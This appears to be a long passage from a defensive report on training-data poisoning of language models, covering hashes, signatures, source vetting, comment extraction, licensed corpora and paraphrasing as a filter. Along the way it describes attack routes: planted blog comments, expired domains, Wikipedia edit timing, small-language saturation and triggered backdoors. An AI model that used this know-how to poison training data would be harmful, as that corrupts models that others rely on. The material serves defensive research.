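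The other defence is to delay releasing the data. Wikipedia could copy an article, hold the copy for a day, and apply any corrections trusted moderators make in that time before releasing it. Lengthening the window from 5 minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. An attacker who wanted 250 edits to survive would then have to make about 2,500 instead of 500, which moderators would be more likely to notice. A day's delay makes almost no difference to a language model. The corrections must come only from trusted moderators, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete good text.

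Both calculations include only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so they leave out edits that nobody noticed. The true recall of a one-day delay must therefore be below 90%. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to favour quiet articles, languages with few moderators, and changes that look acceptable to a human reader but affect a model.

Wikipedia controls the order of its snapshots, so a developer can't randomise it. But Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so a developer could probably get much of the benefit of waiting by taking a snapshot that is a few weeks old and dropping the changes that editors have since reverted.

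### What a signature adds

A hash shows that two copies match, but it doesn't show where the first copy came from. If an attacker breaks into the server that hosts a dataset, they can replace the data and the hash published next to it. A digital signature prevents this as long as the attacker doesn't have the signer's secret key.

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a full system of this kind, called VAMP. The creator of a dataset writes and signs a manifest, a file that describes the data and contains its hashes. A certificate authority, like those used for secure websites, confirms who owns the signing key. The developer verifies the signature and then the hashes before training. For a large dataset, the manifest holds a separate hash for each chunk, so the developer can check chunks in parallel or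 while training runs.

Manifests can also refer to other manifests. If someone filters a dataset and combines it with another, the new manifest refers to both originals, so a later user can trace the result to its sources. VAMP records manifests in a public ledger, which preserves the order of publication and makes it hard to alter a record later. Carlini and colleagues also suggest a public log, to stop a compromised maintainer from giving different versions of a dataset to different users.

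*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of attacks on sound classifiers, shows how this could work for individual samples. Every stage of its pipeline signs its output before the next stage uses it. The samples' hashes go into a Merkle tree, which hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. Changing a single label changes the root, and training stops if the root doesn't match. The number of hashes needed to check one sample against the root grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, and is about 34 for 10 billion documents.

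The last step is to check that the model was trained on the signed dataset, since a developer could verify one dataset and train on another. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a certificate showing that a training run used the declared data. In its experiments, the system was nearly certain to detect substituted data in the amounts known to make poisoning effective, even when it checked only 1% of the run's transitions.

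All these systems need a trusted starting point. Stokes and colleagues assume that the computers, software tools, certificate authorities and ledger are secure, and their chain begins when the dataset's creator signs. Under the NSA guidance, certification has to start with the curators, who should attest as far as they can that the data contained nothing malicious when they published it. That attestation is a human judgement, and the cryptography only preserves it. The chain could start earlier if publishers signed their own pages. VAMP grew out of a system that news organisations use to sign images and video at publication.

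### What datasets and download tools check today

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images: the four LAION sets and the two Conceptual Captions sets, CC-3M and Conceptual 12M. Three other datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes. *DataComp* (2023) did include hashes in CommonPool, its list of 12.8 billion images, and labelled them a safeguard against data poisoning. An audit of CommonPool, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), confirms that users still download each image from its original address.

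Published hashes protect only users who compare their downloads against them. Two older datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig, already included hashes at the time of the study, but nearly all third-party download programs for them did not check them. The most widely used tool for the large image datasets, img2dataset, accounted for about three-quarters of the requests that Carlini and colleagues logged. They added an option to the tool to verify hashes. In October 2026, its page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, still listed verification as off by default. The tool computes a SHA-256 hash of each image it downloads, but unless this is compared with the published hash, it only records what was downloaded. According to the page, users who want to be "extra safe" can check hashes, but some rejected images will be fine.

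Some projects run a weaker check. *Theia* (2026) rebuilt a set of 100,000 disaster images from a list of web addresses and checked that each download was complete and not an error page saved as an image. This protects against broken links and interrupted transfers, but a complete image supplied by a domain's new owner would pass.

Text datasets more often come as finished files. Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation* describes a central repository from which the company's software downloads them. According to the software's reference page, *Builder classes*, the default setting skips the checks on downloaded files, and only the strictest setting compares checksums. The risk is still smaller than with a list of web addresses, because an attacker would have to tamper with the repository or the transfer and couldn't just buy an expired domain.

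The NSA guidance of May 2025 still described Wikipedia snapshots as taken at known times and recommended random order or a waiting period. The guidance may only repeat the 2023 findings, so it is weak evidence about Wikipedia's current procedure.

### A document that was malicious from the start

Suppose a stranger leaves a poisoned comment under an article on a bicycle repair blog in March, and a crawler saves the page two days later. In June, a dataset's maker selects the saved page because the article is well written, adds the page's hash to a Merkle tree and signs the root. A developer downloads the dataset in September and trains a model on it.

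In this example, every check works as designed, but the model still trains on the poisoned comment. The hash matches because nobody has changed the saved page since the crawl. The domain has had the same owner for ten years. The signature is genuine, and the back-pointers lead correctly to the crawl and the blog's address. A certificate for the training run confirms that the developer used exactly the data that the dataset's maker signed. Collecting pages in random order would not have helped, because the comment stayed up for weeks. A waiting period would not have helped either, because the blog has no moderators to correct the page.

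Suppose the blogger noticed the comment in April and deleted it. The saved page still contains the comment and still passes the integrity check. If the maker had instead published a list of addresses with hashes, a developer who fetched the page in September would receive the clean version, find that its hash no longer matched, and discard it. An integrity check accepts only the version that was originally recorded, even when a later version is better.

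Once someone recognises the comment as poison, other developers can use the hash and the back-pointers to find every dataset that includes the page and remove the page before their next training run. Graf and colleagues warn that repairing a model already trained on the page may require retraining it from scratch.

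## Vetting the publishers and pages behind trillions of tokens

Integrity checks preserve whatever text a dataset's maker selected, including the poisoned comment on the bicycle blog. Source vetting has to happen earlier, when the developer selects the text. The most direct method would be to have people read all of it. At one minute per document, reading the hypothetical corpus would take the 83,000 working years calculated earlier (10 billion minutes ÷ 60 ÷ 2,000 hours per year).

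*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) paid people $25 to $30 an hour to label websites. At that wage, reading the corpus once would cost $4 billion to $5 billion.

A developer could instead read a random sample and hope to meet at least one poisoned document. If K of the N documents in a corpus are poisoned, a sample of m documents misses all of them with a probability of about

(1 − K/N)^m ≈ exp(−mK/N).

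Setting this to one half gives m ≈ 0.693 × N/K. For 250 poisoned documents among 10 billion, m is about 28 million documents. The table compares this result with those for the larger attacks discussed earlier.

| Poisoned documents in the corpus | Documents to read for an even chance of meeting one | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (a simple backdoor) | 28 million | 231 working years |
| 9,600 (the same backdoor, if the number needed grows with the corpus) | 722,000 | 6 working years |
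| 500,000 (the full dose for the agent backdoor) | 13,900 | 231 hours |

One person could do the last of these audits in about six weeks, so random reading has some value against very large campaigns. A 95% chance of finding a poisoned document takes about 4.3 times as much reading. All these figures assume that the reader recognises the poison, which is doubtful when it looks like ordinary technical prose. Finding one poisoned document does not remove the others, although its address may suggest where to look for them.

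Software can read every document, though it makes errors of its own. Source vetting is meant to avoid reading them at all, by judging many at once based on where they came from.

### Units of vetting

A developer can vet a whole domain, a single page, an author or a fragment of a page. Smaller units allow finer distinctions but require more decisions, often based on poorer records.

| Unit | Record of origin | Number of units | What slips through |
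|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Web address | 15.9 million in C4, 45.2 million in Dolma | Visitors' text, hacked sites, new owners |
| Page | Web address and crawl date | 9.7 billion in Olmo 3's cleaned web data | Comments, and edits made after vetting |
| Author | Byline or account name, if there is one | Unknown | False names, stolen accounts, many accounts run by one person |
| Fragment | The page's HTML, before text extraction | Often several per page | Planted text that the HTML does not mark as a visitor's |

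### How much text the largest domains supply

The domain counts come from Longpre and colleagues, who studied three public corpora built from Common Crawl: C4, RefinedWeb (with 33.2 million domains) and Dolma, an earlier Allen Institute corpus. If the hypothetical corpus had as many domains as Dolma, each would supply about 220 documents on average, so vetting domains would take about 1/220 as many decisions as vetting pages.

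The labour looks affordable for a large developer. Longpre and colleagues paid $6,972 for 14,228 rows of labels, about 49 cents a row. At that rate, one row for every domain in Dolma would cost about $22 million, and one for each of the 2,000 largest would cost less than $1,000. But these labels recorded visible features of a site, such as advertisements and paywalls. Judging whether a publisher is honest and keeps its site secure would take longer, and there are no known correct answers to check the judgements against.

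The largest domains are the natural place to start, but they supply only a modest share of the text. In April 2024, sites that fully barred at least one AI-related crawler accounted for about 28% of the tokens from C4's 2,000 largest domains, and about 5% of the tokens in all of C4. Even if every token from such sites belonged to the largest domains, their share s of the corpus would have to satisfy

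0.28 × s ≤ 0.05, so s ≤ 0.18.

The limit rises to about 23% after allowing for the margin of error in the 5% estimate, so more than three-quarters of C4 comes from millions of smaller domains. *Organize the Web* (2025) found a similar pattern in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, where a few domains had very many documents and most had few.

Specialised corpora can be much more concentrated. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic websites, 37 hosts supply half of the tokens from ordinary web pages. A small team could examine that many closely. But the share of tokens vetted overstates the protection. The eight highest-yielding hosts supply 33.4% of those tokens but only 4.5% of the documents, because their documents are long. An attacker who needs a certain number of documents could still use the more than 95% that come from other hosts.

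A single domain can also host many publishers. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) lists CNN and the New York Times among its corpus's top domains, but also Blogspot, WordPress and Tumblr, which host blogs by unrelated people. A single decision about Blogspot would cover all of its bloggers. Vetting each subdomain separately would fix this, but it would require many more decisions and split a university into dozens of hosts.

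Once a developer has decided whether to include a domain, applying that decision is easy. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes removing all pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including pages from older crawls. This reduced the English data from 4.9 trillion to 4.5 trillion tokens and the multilingual data from 47 trillion to 45 trillion. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) examined a method that ranks whole domains by how useful their text seems for training and that filled its token budget from only 1,500 domains. Developers could apply a list of trusted domains in the same way, if they had a reliable one.

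### Trusted sites with text by strangers

The central weakness of vetting by domain is that many reputable sites publish text by people they know nothing about. Longpre and colleagues' annotators found a substantial amount of weakly moderated user content on 19.4% of the 2,000 largest domains and 15.1% of a random sample. A list of the 2,000 largest would thus include about 390 such sites, and an attacker could in principle place all 250 poisoned documents on one of them.

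Sites where strangers can post without strong moderation supplied an estimated 28% of the tokens in C4, 40% in RefinedWeb and 37% in Dolma. The margins of error are wide, at 33 percentage points either way for RefinedWeb. The estimates also don't measure how much text strangers wrote. They include text by the sites' owners, which makes the share too high, but omit strongly moderated sites where strangers can also write, such as Wikipedia and the New York Times.

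Traces of comment sections are easy to find in finished corpora. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counted the most frequent ten-token sequences in several of them. The results for C4 and OSCAR, another web corpus, included stock phrases that blog software prints around comment forms.

Excluding every site with weakly moderated content would remove some of the text that developers value most. *Predictive Data Selection* reports that the quality filter for DCLM, a public dataset, favours pages from Reddit, Stack Exchange, Stack Overflow and Physics Forums because it selects for text that resembles questions and answers. Users write most of the text on these sites, so a quality filter can favour pages that a rule about origin would exclude. A developer who uses both has to decide which takes precedence.

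Sites also change owners, sometimes because their domains expire, and Carlini and colleagues found expired domains in image datasets. This is dangerous for a text corpus if the developer vets a domain once and then keeps accepting its pages from later crawls. Approval should therefore expire after a stated period, and the developer should vet the domain again whenever its registration changes.

The same problem arises in reverse when someone vets an old corpus. C4 dates from an April 2019 crawl, but the annotators for *Consent in Crisis* examined the sites as they were about five years later. They had instructions to skip any site that had since been sold or shut down. A site that had changed in less obvious ways would get a label that describes the current site rather than the pages in the corpus.

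### Smaller units

Vetting individual pages would let a developer accept a newspaper's articles and reject its forum, but people can vet only a small selection. Reviewing ten million pages, or 0.1% of the hypothetical corpus, would take about 83 working years and cost $4 million to $5 million. That might be worthwhile for pages that a developer plans to repeat many times during training.

For the rest, the developer needs a rule or a classifier. *Organize the Web* describes a classifier that sorts pages into 24 formats, including news articles, comment sections, question-and-answer forums and user reviews. On pages where a much larger model was confident of the format, the classifier agreed with it 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% in the worst category. The classifier uses the page's text as well as its URL, so it is only partly a provenance control. It also labels each page only by its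 most prominent format, so a long news article with a single poisoned comment would probably be labeled a news article.

A defender would ideally judge a page by its author, but there is usually no reliable record of who wrote it. Many pages name no author, and anyone can invent a byline. Account names are better evidence on sites such as Wikipedia that keep a long public history for each account, but they still don't identify the person behind the account. Graf and colleagues compare their attacker to the operator of a social botnet, who controls many accounts through a site's ordinary public interface. Trusting only accounts above a certain age would slow such an attacker, but it would also exclude newcomers, most of whom are honest.

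The smallest practical unit to vet is a fragment of a page. A page's HTML often marks where the article ends and the comments begin, so a developer could accept the article and reject the comments. Graf and colleagues point out that current pipelines mostly filter whole documents instead.

### Three proposals for comment sections

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the data pipeline but report no tests of them, and no later tests had surfaced by October 2026. The recall of each change is therefore unmeasured, as is the amount of good text it would remove. Figures from the HalfLife study still give some idea of what to expect.

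Comment-aware extraction would treat visitors' text separately from the main text of the page. The developer could delete comments before extracting the text, or filter them more strictly, for example by quality or age. Some of the tools already exist. Resiliparse, the extractor that the Olmo 3 team used, has a documented setting that treats comment sections as main content, and another extractor, Trafilatura, handles comments as a separate category. Yet 71.9% of the planted comments survived extraction with Resiliparse in the HalfLife test. Either Resiliparse was not set to drop comments, or it failed to recognise most of them.

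Removing comment sections looks like the most promising of the three, because it would keep the articles. How well it protects depends on how reliably the software recognises those sections. Even if the software missed only one comment in a hundred, an attacker could place 250 documents within the number of attempts that Graf and colleagues consider feasible. On forums and review sites, visitors' posts are the main text, so removing them would mean dropping the page.

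The second proposal is to flag pages that accept posts without an account, or give them less weight in training. Such pages make up about 23% of pages with comments, which are 3.4% of the crawl, so discarding them all would remove only about 0.8% of crawled pages. If the developer instead sampled them at a tenth of the normal rate, an attacker using them would need about ten times as many attempts.

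But an attacker can register accounts and post on the other 77% of pages with comments. The saved page also shows only whether the form was open on the day of the crawl. Some blogs close comments after a few weeks, so a page could look closed even though a stranger posted on it anonymously a month earlier. The rule would be more reliable if it covered every page with comments, but that would mean losing up to 3.4% of crawled pages.

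Temporal consistency checks would compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag pages where visitors had added text. Common Crawl's archive makes this possible for pages it has captured more than once. A comment already present at the first capture would pass. The check would also flag every page with an active, honest discussion, so the developer would need another rule to decide which new comments to reject.

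One such rule would keep only text that appears in two crawls some months apart. Like a waiting period for Wikipedia edits, this would give moderators time to remove a bad comment. It would not help on an abandoned blog, where a planted comment can stay up as long as the article itself. By contrast, the Olmo 3 pipeline currently keeps the latest version from each group of near-identical pages, the one that has had the most time to collect comments.

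Graf and colleagues also suggest changes websites could make, such as requiring accounts, limiting how fast visitors can post, and flagging repetitive comments. A few software makers could have a large effect. In the larger sample of pages with comment systems, WordPress accounted for 66,541 of the 84,429 pages that accepted posts without an account, or 79%. Its default settings allowed anonymous comments when the researchers installed test copies. A stricter default would probably do more for new sites than for old, unmaintained ones. AI developers don't control any of this, but site owners have their own reasons to want less spam.

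The HalfLife code is public, so a developer could rerun the simulation with each pipeline change. This would at least show how many planted comments each change removes and how much other text it discards.

### How accurate the records are

All vetting depends on accurate records of where text came from. Web corpora usually include each page's address and crawl date, but audits have found that these can be misleading even when they are correct.

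Removing duplicates can make vetting harder by leaving a text recorded under a site that only reposted it. *RefinedGAW*, for example, lists each text once, under the address of the copy that was kept, so its records no longer show every host that published it.

The text saved from an address may also differ from what the site normally publishes. *What's In My Big Data?* found that the most frequently duplicated text in OSCAR, with 1.8 million copies, was a notice telling visitors to register before logging in. Many other duplicates in the corpora it examined were automatic messages that sites had sent to block the crawler.

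Records also help only if somebody examines them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), an audit of C4, ranked the corpus's websites by number of tokens and found, unexpectedly, that the largest was Google's patent search site. A developer can train on a corpus with a URL for every page and still not know its main sources. People outside the developer usually have even less information, as Islam and Zaman's audit showed.

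A publisher's signature would be stronger evidence of origin than a web address. The best-known standard for signed origin records is C2PA, named after the industry coalition that develops it. Its records show who produced a file and how it has been edited, and a signature protects them from later changes. The standard was developed mainly for images, video and audio, which are usually shared as complete files. It is unclear how much ordinary web text had any signed record in 2026.

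Text is harder to cover because people copy passages without the file they came in, and because web pages combine material from several sources. A publisher that signed the whole page would also be signing the comments, but signing only the article would give developers a reliable way to separate the two, which would solve much of the extraction problem. Developers would have to check the signature before reducing the page to plain text, since any change to the text would invalidate the signature.

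Accepting only signed text would exclude every publisher that had not adopted the standard. Until most publishers sign, signatures are more useful for giving a page extra weight than for deciding whether to admit it.

### What strict vetting costs small sites and small languages

Strict vetting favours publishers large enough to have a reputation. Longpre and colleagues labelled sites by purpose, and their labels show how much such vetting would change a corpus. The table gives the share of sites with each purpose, and a site can have more than one.

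| Type of site | 2,000 largest domains | Random sample of domains |
|---|---|---|
| News and periodicals | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Encyclopedias and databases | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| Academic | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Organisations and personal sites | 12.7% | 71.2% |
| Blogs | 3.9% | 15.1% |

Sites run by organisations and individuals supply roughly half of the tokens in all three corpora. Most of these sites have no public reputation that a vetting team could check, so a strict rule would exclude them by default. The developer would lose what small businesses, clubs and hobbyists write about their own subjects, even though very little of it is likely to be poisoned and much of it may appear nowhere else.

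The problem is worse in languages with less text online. A vetting team must hire people who read the language and know its publishers, and with fewer documents to vet, this costs more per document. The largest publishers may also be untrustworthy. Li and colleagues found a large share of state media in Uyghur text, so a rule that treated size as a sign of reliability would tend to admit those outlets ahead of independent writers.

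Relaxing the rules for these languages is also risky because, as Graf and colleagues warn, an attacker may find it easier to saturate a smaller language with poison. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual web dataset, lists 699 million documents in Russian and 61 million in Vietnamese. Supplying 0.1% of a language's documents would take about 699,000 in Russian but only 61,000 in Vietnamese, which is still one of the dataset's larger languages.

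This matters more for slanted claims than for a simple backdoor, because a backdoor may need only a few hundred documents in any language. A developer worried about propaganda therefore has the most reason to be strict in the languages where losing text would do the most harm.

Graf and colleagues see a similar disadvantage for developers who publish their data and filtering tools, because attackers can study both. An attacker could likewise use a published list of trusted domains to decide which sites to target. Keeping the list secret would prevent that, but outsiders couldn't check whether the developer had chosen the domains well. How much attackers gain from such information is still an open question.

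## Whether enough vetted text exists

A developer who admits text only from vetted sources still has to train a good model on what remains. Several teams have tried something similar, though for legal and ethical reasons rather than security. They collected text whose owners permit its use and usually recorded where each document came from.

### Corpora built on permission

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes 7.6 terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources. All of it is meant to be in the public domain or under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose. The sources include research papers, patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, books published in the United States before 1929, open textbooks, program code, wikis and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos.

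Ordinary web pages were the hardest to vet. The team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for pages with a Creative Commons notice, but the notice may cover only one photograph on the page. So they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those that licensed all their content this way.

In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) applied similar rules to more languages and collected about 2 trillion tokens. They drew heavily on libraries and public archives, including about 2 million books from the Internet Archive. When they searched their corpus for FineWeb's 1,000 largest domains, they found less than 2% of the pages, so most of their text is material that web corpora lack.

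The Apertus models, from a group of Swiss universities, follow a much looser rule. According to *Apertus*, the team started from public web datasets and removed sites whose robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may collect, blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. If they found no such file, they treated the text as usable. An abandoned blog with open comments would pass this test, because nobody is left to opt out.

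| Corpus | Tokens (trillions) | Rule for admission | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | About 1 | Public domain or open licence | Papers, patents, court records, books, code, wikis, forums |
| Common Corpus | 2 | Public domain or open licence | Government records, old books and periodicals, papers, code |
| Apertus training data | 15 | Owner has not opted out | Web crawls |

A looser rule admits more text. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Apertus 1.5*, from the image data for the next version of these models. For one large collection of web pages with pictures, excluding known objectors removed about 2% of the data, while admitting only domains in their database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%. Much of that loss probably came from a poor match between the database and the collection, since the database covered domains from a text dataset.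 The comparison still gives a rough idea of how much data a developer could lose by changing the default from "admit unless listed" to "reject unless listed".

### What the resulting models gave up

In the fairest comparison, Kandpal and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data, using 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on FineWeb, filtered web text with no licence rule, did best on most benchmarks. The Common Pile model did best on two sets of exam-style questions, MMLU and ARC, but did clearly worse on tests of everyday reasoning, such as choosing a sensible way to do a household task.

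The Common Pile paper cites research linking performance on one of these everyday tests to text about hobbies and sports, and to tutorials and personal blogs, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile. Strict vetting also tends to exclude such sites, since few of them have a reputation to check. The Common Pile experiment is the best available measure of what a developer would lose through strict vetting, although the models were small and trained on little text.

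Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens. It beat models with the same size and token budget on more than half of the benchmarks and did best on code. A second model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was also competitive. But the comparison models dated from 2023 and 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most benchmarks. No openly licensed corpus comes close to that size.

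Apertus shows how well a model can perform when trained on more text, chosen under a weaker rule. The table compares pretrained models on six tests of general language understanding and on MMLU, which depends more on factual knowledge.

| Model | General language (average, %) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 65.2 |
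| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 83.3 |

On general language tasks, the Apertus models match Llama and come close to Qwen, but the larger one is 11 to 18 points behind in factual knowledge. The missing sites are probably not the only cause of this gap. About 40% of the Apertus data is in languages other than English, while MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, is in English. The Apertus team also suspected that the larger model's learning rate was too low, and Xu and colleagues later got better results by doubling it.

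### Why a clear licence is not a security check

A licence gives others permission to use a text but doesn't ensure that the text is true or harmless. An attacker who writes a poisoned document owns the copyright and can license it to anyone.

Some sites license their users' posts automatically. Stack Exchange publishes questions and answers under a Creative Commons licence, and comments on a GitHub project fall under that project's licence. A stranger's post can therefore enter the Common Pile properly licensed. The table sorts some of the corpus's sources by who can add to them, which matters far more for security than the licence does. The second column is a rough judgement based on the nature of each source.

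| Source in the Common Pile | Who can add text |
|---|---|
| Books from before 1929, old court decisions | Nobody, except by altering the digital copy |
| Government documents, parliamentary debates | Officials and elected members |
| Videos from about 2,000 hand-picked YouTube channels | The channel owners |
| Research papers, patents | Authors, after varying amounts of review |
| Wikis, Stack Exchange, GitHub discussions, chat logs | Almost anyone |

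Old books are probably the safest text in the corpus because an attacker cannot add a passage to a book printed in 1910. An attacker could still change the scanned file, but an integrity check would detect the change if someone had recorded the file's hash beforehand.

Licence records are also unreliable. Kandpal and colleagues describe "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work with a false licence. They left out OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, because its licence information is often wrong, but Langlais and colleagues used it to build most of their science collection. The same paper's licence could thus be treated as clear in one corpus and doubtful in the other. Since licence records are unreliable even though many lawyers and publishers care about them, developers should expect records of who wrote a comment to be worse.

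The Apertus developers deliberately put poison in their data for research. They planted false facts about Pokémon, with 50 documents for each fact, and a harmless backdoor that makes the model answer in German, with 50 example conversations that each appeared twice. They published all of this poison, so it has a public record as well as a known author and full permission, but a model might still learn the wrong thing from it.

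### How much text there is

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl's archive at more than 300 billion pages, probably containing over 100 trillion tokens. This is a rough guide to the stock of public web text because it leaves out pages behind logins and paywalls and everything that exists only on paper, but counts a page again each time the crawler revisits it.

Cleaning can be expected to remove most web text. The Olmo 3 pipeline kept only about 4% of the documents it extracted, partly because it discarded non-English text and partly because so many pages were duplicates.

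| Text available | Trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, all captures | Over 100 |
| Olmo 3's pool of cleaned text, mostly English | 9.3 |
| Common Corpus | 2 |
| Common Pile | About 1 |

*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) lists training data of 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek V3, about 15 trillion for Llama 3.3 and up to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. Langlais and colleagues give 14 to 36 trillion for models recent in 2025. DeepSeek's 2026 models used more than 32 trillion. A developer who wanted that much text in English alone would have to use the entire Olmo 3 pool more than three times.

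In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, predicted that developers would run out of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032, as *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports. Among the published figures above, the largest corpus of 2026, the first year of that window, is no bigger than the largest of 2025. Tightening supply could explain this, but so could developers deciding that better data helps more than extra data, or spending their computing budget elsewhere.

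There is clearly not enough openly licensed text for the largest training runs. The Common Pile and Common Corpus together supply at most about 3 trillion tokens, and they overlap, since both include openly licensed papers from the research repository arXiv. Even with 3 trillion tokens, a training run of 10 trillion would have to go through the combined text more than three times, and a run of 36 trillion would have to go through it 12 times.

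### Sites that block crawlers

Many publishers now refuse to supply text for AI training. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the effect of respecting these refusals. They took FineWeb-Edu, a web dataset filtered for educational value, and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8% of the tokens. Estimates from April 2024 for three other web corpora ranged from 5% to 7%.

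Terms of service would exclude much more. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that such terms restricted 45% of C4 in 2024. These terms do not block crawlers, so their effect on supply depends on whether developers obey them and what courts decide.

Fan and colleagues measured the effect of losing the missing 8% by training models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with and without the blocking sites. The average score on ten general benchmarks was 42.5% with those sites and 42.8% without them. When the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the tokens, the average was 42.6%. Because they trained only one model on each dataset, differences this small can't be distinguished from noise.

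In narrower tests, the model trained without the blocking sites did worse on facts taken from tables and lists and on false statements designed to mislead models. In a separate test, adding the excluded medical sites back late in training improved medical knowledge.

Fan and colleagues suggest that general knowledge held up because many smaller publishers cover the same topics. If they are right, a model may be able to do without the big publishers as long as it keeps the small ones. That helps little if a developer wants to vet every source, because the small sites are too numerous to vet. The Common Pile experiment removed most of both, and everyday knowledge suffered.

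Blocking also leaves behind text whose origin is less well documented. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with New York Times articles. Removing the sites that block crawlers reduced the share of these documents only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had republished the articles. A developer who respects the newspaper's refusal therefore loses the original articles but keeps many copies, which someone else could have altered. Removing the blocking sites also lowered the proportion of news articles and raised that of personal blogs.

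### More pages and more languages

A developer who is short of text can use lower-ranked web pages. Olmo 3's final mix, for example, used only about a third of its cleaned web pages. But adding these pages makes origin harder to establish, because most of them come from small sites that nobody has vetted. It also removes some accidental protection. In the HalfLife test, dropping the quality filter would roughly double the share of planted comments that reach the corpus.

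Adding languages brings in much more text, but checks are weakest for this text. *Apertus* lists about 4.6 billion documents in FineWeb2, its main source of multilingual text, compared with 9.7 billion in Olmo 3's cleaned English web data. The first Apertus models used text in 1,811 languages, and the team applied no quality or toxicity filter for all but the largest 20 because there was too little text to spare. Langlais and colleagues cite an audit of older multilingual datasets in which less than half of the text in many of them was usable, and 15 sources contained no usable text.

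Tools for filtering text by quality are improving. Xu and colleagues trained a quality classifier on many languages at once, extended the filter to the 100 largest and kept only the top 10% of documents in each. This raises the standard of the writing, but a fluent page of propaganda could still score well. Vetting by origin still requires people who know the publishers, and any developer is unlikely to have such people for most of the 1,811 languages.

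### Books, PDFs and purchased archives

The origin of scanned books is easier to establish than that of almost any other source. A library record gives the author, publisher and year, and the institution that made the scan can be held responsible for it. The main drawback is that copyright limits the openly available supply to old books, so a model trained mostly on them would learn far more about the nineteenth century than about the present one.

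Scanning can also change the text, because the software that turns page images into characters makes mistakes, especially with old type. Kandpal and colleagues discarded documents full of these errors, while Langlais and colleagues built tools to correct them. Corrected text no longer matches the scan exactly, so a developer who wants to trace a sentence to its page should keep both versions.

PDFs from the web differ from books, though people often mention the two together. They supply 14% of the tokens in Olmo 3's mix and about 11% of the text in the first two stages of Apertus 1.5. Their one clear advantage over web pages is that passing visitors can't leave comments on them, so an attacker would have to upload a file or control a site that hosts one. But the record of a PDF's origin is usually just a web address, and anyone can produce a document that looks like a technical report.

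Buying text gives the developer a named supplier and a contract. *Facts Fade Fast* reports that the data for OpenAI's GPT-4o included paywalled content and archives obtained through partnerships. A newspaper that sells its archive could leave out the comments and supply dates, authors and hashes with the articles, which would solve several of the problems that make web pages hard to vet. An archive bought from a forum would still consist of text written by strangers.

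Purchased data has drawbacks besides its price. Outsiders usually can't inspect it, so they have to take the developer's word for how carefully anyone checked it. Teams that publish their training data can't use purchased data, and Xu and colleagues exclude paywalled and closed sources. Purchases also couldn't easily replace the open web. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote the text in a pretraining corpus would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages.

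### Repeating vetted text

A developer can train on the best text several times instead of finding new text. This leaves the record of origin unchanged and lets the same vetting serve more training. Kandpal and colleagues planned for at most six passes over any source in their 1-trillion-token run. In their longer run, some sources appeared up to 16 times, and the model still performed competitively with others of the same size and budget. They expect that less repetition would have worked better. Researchers were still studying how fast a repeated token loses value in October 2026, when *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* appeared.

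The security gain depends on how much cleaner the repeated text is than the rest of the corpus. Suppose 1,000 poisoned documents are spread evenly through a corpus. Training ten times on a random tenth of it would repeat about 100 of them ten times each, giving the same 1,000 exposures as training once on the whole corpus. If vetting reduced those 100 documents to 10, the model would have only 100 exposures. No experiment has yet compared repeats of one poisoned document with an equal number of different ones, so the real benefit could be larger or smaller.

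Even if text is repeated in training, having people read all of it is impractical. Ten million pages of 1,000 tokens would cost $4 million to $5 million to review at the rates in the previous section. Repeated ten times, they would fill 1% of a 10-trillion-token run. For the rest, the developer would still have to rely on decisions about whole domains and collections.

### Text written by models

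Developers also use language models to write training text, often by rewriting web pages in a cleaner style. If rewriting removed poison, developers could accept pages of unknown origin and train only on the rewrites.

Graf and colleagues tested this idea by planting four kinds of poison in web pages that had passed every quality filter, using roughly 250 to 300 pages for each kind. They split the pages into passages of up to 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, paraphrase each passage in the style of Wikipedia. They then checked how often the poison remained.

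| Kind of poison | What they looked for | Pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | The repeated passage | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
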